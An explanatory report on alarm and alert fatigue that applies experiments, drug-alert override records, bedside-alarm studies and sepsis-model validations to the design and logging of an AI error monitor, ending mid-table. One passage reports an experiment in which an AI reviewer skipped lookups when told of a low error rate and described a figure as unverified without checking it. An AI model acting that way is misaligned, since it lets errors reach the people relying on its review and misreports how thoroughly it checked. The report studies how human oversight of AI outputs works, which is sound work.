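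Many people match their response rate to the alarm's precision, acting on about a quarter of alarms when a quarter are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found this pattern in about 90% of 138 students, whose alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them. Someone who matches at 25% precision and can't tell true alarms from false ones makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who ignores every alarm.

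Matching was less common in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, where 35 of the 56 students ignored or accepted nearly all their alarms. The average response rates at low precision still looked like matching because they averaged students who ignored almost every alarm with students who didn't. A manager who sees only a team's average response rate could mistake a similar mix for matching.

If reviewers matched the share of flags they open to the share that are right, they would open a random 54% of the strict setting's flags and find 12.2 errors a day, instead of the 22.5 they would find by opening them all. At a 10% threshold, they should open every flag.

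### When people can check the alarm

A reviewer can usually look at the evidence behind a flag. Manzey and colleagues allowed this in their second experiment, where 80 new students could find out for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, and the students had to stop the arithmetic to do it.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even at 10% precision, students checked most alarms, and only two of the 32 students in the 10% and 30% groups ignored more than half of theirs in the second block. Students responded correctly to 98% of alarms at 10% precision, but to only 82% at 70% and 87% at 90%. They did worse with the more precise alarms because they often trusted them without checking. Reviewers who trusted a precise monitor that much might change correct outputs just because they were flagged.

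Checking alarms took time from the arithmetic. In the three groups with precision of 50% or less, students completed an average of 60.5 sums per block, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. A third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. This changed little, and only three students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth experiment added another task, and the heavier workload did affect how students dealt with alarms.

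These results suggest that false flags are less likely to make reviewers ignore a monitor when checking is easy and there is time for it. A flag that points to the doubtful sentence makes checking easier, and a flag budget helps leave time for it. Because the students were randomly assigned, the differences between groups within each experiment can be attributed to precision. But they worked in blocks of about 13 minutes with only a bonus at stake, so the experiments can't show what a reviewer does after a year of mostly false flags.

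### Compliance and reliance

False alarms might also change what people do when no alarm sounds. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm, and "reliance" to mean taking no action and making no extra checks while the alarm is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for failures. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the others had one that made 32 mistakes in 80 trials, either all misses or all false alarms. The table shows how well each group detected failures, measured by d′, and how fast it responded when the alarm correctly announced one. A higher d′ means better ability to tell failures from normal readings.

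| Alarm | Detection (d′) | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (same failures, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse on the gauge than students with no alarm at all. They also made larger joystick errors than the perfect-alarm group on trials when nothing failed and the alarm stayed silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge during silence, but they seem to have kept looking at it. False alarms therefore harmed both compliance and reliance, while misses harmed only reliance.

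The false-alarm-prone system had a precision of 56%, close to the strict setting's 54%, but it was a much worse alarm. It sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, including 80% of those without a failure, whereas the strict setting flags only 2% of correct outputs. The experiment also had only about eight students per group.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler directly measured the shift in people's criterion for reporting a target. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, which was present half the time. In some blocks, they first saw a red light if the 3 was likely to be there or a green light if it was not. Compliance was how much more willing students became to report a 3 after a red light than with no light, and reliance was how much less willing they became after a green one.

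When the green light was right 90% of the time, students relied on it if the red light was 95% precise. If the red light was only 75% precise, they didn't rely on the green light at all, although it was still right 90% of the time. Compliance with the red light was about the same whether the green light was right 75% or 95% of the time. Students would have done better by simply following the lights.

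Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, all students left unflagged containers alone when at least 86% of those containers were good, however many false alarms they had seen. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they reduce reliance. There are exceptions even for compliance, such as *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a 2026 study of road-hazard warnings in which participants ignored the cues at both high and low reliability.

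False flags could lose an office time if they made reviewers doubt the outputs that the monitor didn't flag. At the strict setting, only 2.9% of unflagged outputs are wrong, which is below the 10% threshold for a 5-minute review. Reviewers who checked them anyway would have less time for outputs that are more likely to be wrong.

### When errors are rare

People also miss what they are searching for more often when it seldom appears. Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in visual search in 2005. A shift in criterion is one possible cause. In the table of criteria above, the same reviewer corrects 86% of errors among the strict setting's flags but only 32% when opening every output, because just one output in 20 is wrong.

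If real reviewers behave at all like this, reviewing everything finds fewer errors than the earlier calculations assumed. In the model, it produces 15.9 corrections a day, compared with 19.4 from the strict flags. A monitor can therefore help reviewers notice errors as well as save them time, because it raises the share of errors among the outputs they see.

The same effect can spoil an audit of unflagged outputs. A random sample of 500 outputs that the strict setting left unflagged would contain about 14 errors. The reviewer in the model would correct about three of them, and the organisation would conclude that the monitor misses far fewer errors than it does. Auditors who know that errors are rare and serious could use a more lenient criterion than the reviewer in the model does. An organisation can test its auditors by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many they find.

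### Thirty-six weeks of recruitment alerts

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed doctors in ordinary practice for much longer. They randomly assigned 178 physicians to receive alerts when a patient might be suitable for a clinical trial, and recorded the responses for 36 weeks. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, physicians responded to about 50% of alerts at first and 35% in the last week, while the share of alerts that led to a referral fell from about 33% to 9%.

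The response rate declined by 2.7% per two-week period. Eighteen such declines would reduce a 50% response rate to about 31%, roughly the level Embi and Leonard observed. Responses fell faster among community physicians than among those at universities.

The random assignment in Embi and Leonard's study doesn't establish that alert fatigue caused the decline in responses, though the study is often read as experimental proof of it. The assignment determined which physicians received alerts, not how many they received, and the decline happened over time within the group that received them. Fatigue may explain the trend, but physicians might also have referred their most suitable patients to the clinical trial early, or learned which patients it would reject. These explanations fit the steeper fall in referrals as well as fatigue does.

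To isolate how the number of alerts affects reviewers, an experimenter would have to assign them different flag rates and follow the reviewers for months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments on repeated use. Records of drug-alert overrides and of response times to bedside alarms can cover longer periods of real work, but they usually lack random assignment.

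### Clinicians checking AI output

People who check AI output can also err by trusting it too much, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made up the suggestions, so these figures show how much misplaced trust can lower accuracy, not how often it does so in a clinic.

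Recent randomized trials found that AI assistance did more good than harm. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians with AI support included the right diagnosis in their top three for 57.5% of cases, versus 37.2% without it. They rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. But GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the clinicians must have rejected much good advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial, in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. Of 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, 9.1% changed from wrong to right, and more diagnoses improved than worsened.

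*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial most similar to using an error monitor. In it, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. An AI model gave a prediction for each cause. For one randomly chosen group, the system hid predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. About 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong.

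On these difficult decisions, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who saw the deferral message were significantly more likely to leave a real condition untreated than when they had worked without AI. The increase was larger among clinicians who had never used AI in practice. The message evidently changed their judgement, perhaps because some took it as a hint that the condition was absent. This trial contradicts the common assumption in simulations of monitors that a person told to decide alone will perform as if there were no AI.

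### Whether unflagged outputs get less scrutiny

Jabbour and colleagues didn't measure how closely clinicians examined the predictions that remained visible, and the other trials here had no error monitor. It is therefore largely untested whether people read unflagged outputs less carefully, although they could easily mistake a missing flag for approval.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. Its 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with a language model. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, but only 35% of the time if one did. Physicians also accepted correct advice more often when a source supported it (77% versus 34%). The researchers did not randomly assign the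 support, which depended on how physicians rated the sources, so wrong answers with a supporting source may also have been more convincing in other ways.

People who use AI outputs may not catch many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

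Suppose users in the running example would notice a third of all errors without a monitor, or 16.7 a day. With the strict setting, reviewers could correct 22.5 errors and users could catch a third of the remaining 27.5, for a total of 31.7, which is 15 more than without the monitor. If users stopped looking because they knew a monitor was running, the total would be 22.5, only 5.8 more than without it. An organisation could measure this loss by planting errors in unflagged outputs and comparing how many are noticed by users who know about the monitor and by users who don't.

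### AI reviewers of AI drafts

AI systems increasingly check work too, and experimenters can control what these systems are told about it. In October 2026, Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs drafted by another AI model (*Counting the Bandages*, 2026). Each brief contained nine figures, which the reviewer could look up one by one. The prompt counted a lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

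Lijo planted errors in 30% of the drafts. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 9 of the 40 briefs. The reviewer corrected every error that a lookup exposed, so all the misses came from checking less. If the true error rate had been 3%, skipping the check would have been the better choice given the costs stated in the prompt.

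A warning to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing. The experiment tested one model with explicit costs, so it provides no direct evidence about people. The result suggests that organisations using AI reviewers should measure the drafter's error rate on recent outputs before putting a figure in the prompt.

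## Records of drug alerts and clinical reminders

Electronic health records contain far more responses to warnings than any experiment does. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose looks wrong. It may also show clinical reminders, such as one that the patient is due for a vaccine. The logs cover millions of real decisions, but without random assignment.

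### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most drug alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite override rates of 49% to 96% from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found rates of 46% to 96% in 23 studies from before and after that review.

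Recent override rates at individual hospitals are often above 90%. Clinicians at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). The rate was 95.2% for 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). It was 92% for 7,098 interaction alerts in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Even for very severe interactions, prescribers overrode 88% of alerts in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

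Some systems have lower override rates. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found a rate of 64% in a Korean emergency department, where alerts appear as a line of text inside the order and don't interrupt the physician. But hospitals also define overrides differently. Yoo and colleagues counted a dose alert as heeded if the physician adjusted the dose. At the Baltimore hospital studied in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), doctors could accept an alert only by erasing the order. If they kept the drug and arranged closer monitoring, the log showed an override.

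### When an override is the right response

Reviewers who made no mistakes would still override every false flag, which in the running example means 46% of flags at the strict setting, 61% at the middle one and 78% at the loose one. A high override rate can therefore reflect an imprecise monitor rather than careless reviewers.

Drug alerts often have very low precision. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned problems the doctor was already dealing with. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right ten times in eleven but would miss all the alerts that justified action.

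The Alabama allergy alerts had a similar problem. Fewer than 10% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. For 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and for 52%, the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that software could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts on these grounds, but they didn't test whether that would be safe.

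Even when there is a good reason to override an alert, the clinician may not have considered it. In Alabama, clinicians still overrode 98.8% of alerts when the hospital had no record of the patient receiving the drug, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. The clinicians studied in *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* were more selective. Their odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already taken the drug.

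To judge whether overrides are appropriate, researchers usually have pharmacists or physicians check them against the patient's chart and clinical guidelines. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the appropriate share ranged from 29% to 100%. One of them, a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, illustrates how badly override rates can mislead:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
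|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |

Clinicians made far more mistakes with the interaction alerts, but a manager who looked only at override rates would try to fix the allergy alerts first.

The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on who reviews them and which ones they review. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covers interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years, reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, rather than 12%. The study sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the 68% may not apply to other clinicians. The hospital pharmacists in the study of very severe interactions recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

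Two pharmacists in a study by Alsaidan and colleagues reviewed 307 overridden alerts and judged 79.5% of the overrides appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, but duplicate-drug alerts made up 80% of all alerts. Weighting each type by its share of all overrides raises the appropriate share to about 87%. That would still leave more than half a million inappropriate overrides in two and a half years, although the estimate depends heavily on 37 duplicate-drug alerts.

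### Ancker and colleagues' study of 112 clinicians

Ancker and colleagues studied two possible reasons why clinicians stop accepting alerts. One was overload, in which people receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which people gradually stop responding to a familiar alert. The researchers used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records covered 430,803 patient encounters and contained 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts.

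A reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it suggested. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Ancker and colleagues compared acceptance rates using a statistical model that adjusted for several differences between clinicians. The results are rate ratios, so 0.70 means a 30% lower acceptance rate.

| Difference between clinicians | Rate ratio for accepting reminders | 95% confidence interval |
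|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per encounter | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Share of repeated reminders 5 percentage points higher | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| 100 more encounters per year | 1.01 | 1.00 to 1.02 |
| One more drug alert per encounter | 1.91 | 1.39 to 2.64 |

These are relative changes, so a 30% reduction would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. The unadjusted figures show the same pattern. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per encounter accepted 15.8% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7%.

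Of a typical clinician's reminders, 26% were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Clinicians overrode 88% of later repeats if they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it.

Clinicians who saw more patients or had more encounters in a year accepted about the same share of reminders as their colleagues. But these annual totals are a crude measure of workload and can't show whether a clinician was rushed when a particular reminder appeared.

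The test for desensitisation used six reminders introduced during the study, with data from 46 clinicians. Acceptance did not generally decline over time, unlike the response to clinical-trial alerts that Embi and Leonard observed. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for people over 65 peaked early and then dropped, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders is a small sample. The clinicians were also already receiving thousands of others a year, so they may have become desensitised to reminders in general before the new ones arrived.

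### Why the 30% figure is not a causal estimate

Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not change how many reminders anyone received, so their result doesn't establish that adding one reminder per encounter would reduce a given clinician's acceptance by 30%, or that removing one would restore it.

Low acceptance could itself increase both the number of reminders and the share that are repeats. If a clinician dismisses a reminder about an overdue test and nobody orders the test, the reminder may appear again at the next visit. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) reports an extreme case at a children's hospital in Ohio, where an alert fired several hundred times for one patient and would have stopped only if a nurse had completed a particular record.

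Clinicians who receive more reminders may also have patients with more complicated illnesses, for whom standard advice is less often suitable. The model adjusted for the average number of conditions per patient, but that is only a rough measure of complexity. The last row of the table is another reason for caution, because read as cause and effect, it would mean that showing clinicians more drug alerts nearly doubles their acceptance of reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that the result instead reflects a hidden difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take.

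The additional reminders may also have been less useful than the others. Acceptance would then fall because marginal precision is low, as with the loose setting in the running example, even if nobody became tired or overloaded. Ancker and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no assessment of whether each reminder was relevant.

The model behind the 30% figure applies the same percentage drop to every additional reminder, so it can't show whether acceptance falls suddenly at some point or whether there is a range in which more reminders do no harm.

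The drug alerts provide even less evidence, because clinicians accepted under 1% of them. At an acceptance rate of 0.3%, a clinician who receives 1,000 drug alerts a year accepts three, and a 30% fall would mean accepting about one fewer. The rate ratio for an additional drug alert per encounter was 1.39, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 4.39, so the true effect could be anywhere from a large fall in acceptance to a fourfold rise. Nurse practitioners were about 4.6 times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, a difference large enough to detect even with so few acceptances.

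### Studies that found no link

The review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. A later study of interaction alerts by Bryant and colleagues also found none. These results count against the idea that more alerts always mean more overrides, but they don't show that alert volume is harmless. The hospitals compared across studies differ in software, alert rules and definitions of an override, which could hide a real effect. An effect would also be hard to detect where override rates are already near 95%, because they have little room to rise.

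Ancker and colleagues cite a study of warfarin alerts that measured a more relevant outcome, inappropriate overrides. The only factor linked to these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. The study was a small review of past charts, so it has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect.

This research does not establish a safe number of flags. The survey *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* notes that there is little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate. An organisation can calculate how many flags its reviewers have time for, but it has to find out from its own records whether they keep responding well at that number.

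### Switching alerts off

Before-and-after studies follow one hospital through a change, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different clinicians. In January 2014, the Baltimore hospital stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. Researchers compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

| Measure | Before | After |
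|---|---|---|
| Drug orders that triggered an alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Alerted orders that clinicians erased | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The last three rows cover orders that triggered only one alert. Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% (398 of 19,217) before the change to 3.9% (175 of 4,461) afterwards, but the mix of alerts also changed, so the rise may not reflect relief from fatigue. If clinicians had accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones throughout, the overall rates would have been the same without any change in behaviour. The researchers couldn't separate the two severities in the earlier data, and they acknowledge that acceptance of severe alerts may not have changed.

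Duplicate-drug and allergy alerts are a better test because the hospital did not change their rules. If fewer interruptions made clinicians more attentive, they should have accepted more of these alerts too. They did not, although alerts overall had fallen by more than a third. Perhaps alerts on 16% of orders were still too many, or five months was too short to change old habits.

Clinicians accepted a larger share of alerts but saw far fewer of them, so the number of erased orders fell from about 3,300 to 2,900. The change also spared clinicians alerts on about 22,600 orders. The study did not measure harm to patients, so it can't show whether this was a good trade. Anyone who tightens a monitor's cut-off should likewise track both the number of errors corrected and the percentage of flags accepted.

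Other attempts to reduce alerts had mixed results. Ancker and colleagues report that pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% when a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The Baltimore researchers cite two other studies in which hospitals reduced alerts but the share accepted did not change.

Removing low-value alerts still saves time, even if it doesn't improve attention. Chaparro and colleagues found that 25 of their hospital's nearly 170 interruptive alerts produced 90% of the volume. They cut the total from 7,250 firings a week to 4,400 by redesigning, retargeting or removing those alerts. Some had been going to radiologists and pathologists, who could not act on them. A few clinicians in one specialty received nearly half of another alert's firings because it conflicted with the way they worked.

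The team also checked for unwanted effects. After switching off a reminder to review patients' tobacco history, it kept tracking how often clinicians recorded such reviews. An organisation that stops flagging one type of AI error should similarly keep sampling outputs for that error.

### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital can make serious alerts look different instead of removing minor ones. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a study in which Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose software sorted alerts into severity tiers, and 34% at the hospital whose software did not.

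This difference is much larger than any the alert reductions achieved, but it comes from comparing two hospitals rather than from changing one. The figure of exactly 100% also suggests that clinicians may not have had a choice. Software that blocks an order until the prescriber complies would produce full acceptance without anyone paying closer attention.

Clinicians also need a reason to trust how alerts are ranked into tiers. In Baltimore, clinicians accepted 3.9% of the drug interaction alerts that a commercial database classed as severe, about half the rate for duplicate-drug alerts. The operator of an error monitor can test its tiers by measuring the precision and the average harm of an error in each tier.

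### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers often treat a high override rate as proof of alert fatigue, but they rarely define fatigue precisely enough to detect it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians. Only one had an operational definition, meaning an explicit test for whether fatigue is present, and it measured fatigue by the number of alerts. That number is a suspected cause of fatigue, so using it as the measure assumes the link that researchers need to test. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

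Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. For an error monitor, the most important appropriate response is correcting the error behind a true flag, so the operator should track the response rate.

The table shows why the override rate is a poor substitute. It covers three invented months, each with 20 working days at the strict setting, in which reviewers dismiss every false flag.

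| Month | True flags | False flags | True flags corrected | Override rate | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 450 | 380 | 400 | 52% | 89% |
| Reviewers become less attentive | 450 | 380 | 300 | 64% | 67% |
| AI system improves, so only 2% of outputs are wrong | 180 | 392 | 160 | 72% | 89% |

The override rate rises most when the AI system improves and the reviewers work as well as before, so an operator who relied on this rate would raise the alarm when neither had gotten worse.

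Ray and colleagues present their measure as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It would miss fatigue that was already present during the baseline period, for example in reviewers who came from another job with many false alarms. A fall in the response rate may also have a cause other than fatigue. In the signal-detection model, even alert and careful reviewers may correct fewer true flags when precision drops.

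### What a monitor's operator should log

To calculate the response rate, a second person has to check a random sample of dismissed flags, because a log of clicks doesn't show which of them were true. Preferably, this person doesn't know that a colleague has already dismissed them. In the baseline month above, 50 of the 430 dismissed flags (12%) were true. In the month when reviewers became less attentive, 150 of 530 (28%) were true. A sample of 100 dismissed flags would usually be enough to detect a change that large, but not a small one. Checking the sample would take just over 8 hours a month, which the time left from unused reviews under the strict setting could cover on average.

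For every flag, the operator should record:

- the monitor's score, the type of suspected error and its likely severity
- whether the flag repeats an earlier one about the same problem
- when the monitor raised the flag, when a reviewer opened it and how long the review took
- what the reviewer did, with separate entries for correcting the output, withholding it, passing it on and dismissing the flag
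- which reviewer handled it, and how many flags that person had already seen that day.

These records let the operator compare response rates for similar flags, so they don't mistake a change in the mix of flags for a change in behaviour. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also recommends tracking how alerts are distributed across roles and what happens to patients afterwards, rather than relying on a single override rate.

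The reasons reviewers give for dismissing a flag are less reliable. In the Saudi hospitals, physicians selected no reason for 38% of overrides, and another 43% had only the label "Physician Approved Override". Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were meaningless characters. A short list of specific reasons, such as "output is correct" or "already fixed", may work better, but the operator should still check a sample.

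Review times can mislead too. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some said they could recognise a familiar alert at a glance and deal with it properly, while others described clicking through alerts automatically. Both habits would produce very short times in a log. Newton and colleagues recommend both asking clinicians about their experience of fatigue and measuring their behaviour.

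If the response rate falls for several months while precision and the mix of flags stay about the same, the operator has reason to suspect fatigue and could try a tighter cut-off. An organisation with enough reviewers could introduce the tighter cut-off at a randomly chosen time for each reviewer to test whether it raises response rates.

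## Bedside alarms and AI warnings in clinical use

Drug-alert logs record whether a clinician dismissed an alert, but rarely how quickly anyone responded or what happened to the patient. Studies of bedside alarms and AI warnings fill some of that gap. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or oxygen level looks abnormal, and researchers can time how long a nurse takes to arrive. AI warning systems predict dangerous conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a few studies have tracked whether the patients survived. Both kinds of system flag patients rather than AI outputs, but the staff who respond to them also have limited time and see many false flags.

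### How many bedside alarms are false

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two patients would hear about one every four minutes.

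Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled any of six serious heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. That figure doesn't cover the other types of alarm among the 2.5 million recorded. Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. An error monitor can have the same problem if it flags real errors that are too trivial to correct. Its precision will be high, but reviewers may still learn that its flags are seldom worth opening.

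Some of the excess alarms had causes that a hospital could fix without missing more emergencies. Monitors kept sounding for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in patients who had it all the time. They also miscounted heartbeats when the signal was weak in some electrodes' recordings but clear in others. Drew and colleagues recommend using all available recordings and sounding the atrial-fibrillation alarm only when the condition starts or stops.

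### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on a general ward.

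The researchers then selected alarms of potentially critical types that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient over the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous 2 hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
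| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

On the ward, nurses' median response time was about the same after 80 non-actionable alarms as after a few, but their slowest responses became much slower. A manager who tracked only the median would have missed this. In both units, the difference between the group with the fewest non-actionable alarms and each of the other two groups was statistically significant, but the difference between those two was not.

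This is closer than an override rate to a dose-response measure, which relates the size of an exposure to the size of its effect. The number of recent alarms varies within a single nurse's shift, and the response is measured in minutes. An override rate partly reflects how precise the alerts are. Here, the message sent to the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so nurses outside the room had little information beyond what they already knew about the patient.

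That knowledge is also one reason the result may not reflect fatigue. A nurse who has just checked a restless infant several times has good reason to expect another false alarm from the same loose sensor. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a sensor that nobody fixes keeps producing alarms. A second, sicker patient might also have kept the nurse away while alarms accumulated. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or illness severity.

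A larger study from the same hospital, published in 2017, covered 100 patients, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, and its statistical model accounted for several factors at once. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses responded faster if they had less than a year's experience, had only one patient or had already responded to an alarm from that patient. They responded slightly more slowly with each hour of the shift. They also responded faster when no family member was present, whereas many nurses surveyed for *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* said they responded faster when parents were in the room.

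Nurses in the larger study took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. The hospital concludes that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, much of the delay was sensible triage. An organisation that times its reviewers should therefore measure response times separately for flags that turn out to be true and serious, because a slow average may do no harm.

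### Sepsis warnings and the number of false alerts

Epic, a large US supplier of health-record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12% for admitted patients.

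Epic released a second version in 2022. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but an antibiotic order often meant that a doctor already suspected an infection. The second uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

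Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. They set the cut-off at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The share of encounters flagged, shown in the table, is calculated from the study's other figures.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Encounters flagged | Precision per encounter | Evaluations per sepsis case within 4 hours | Cut-off score |
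|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | about 19% | 13% | 69 | 14 |
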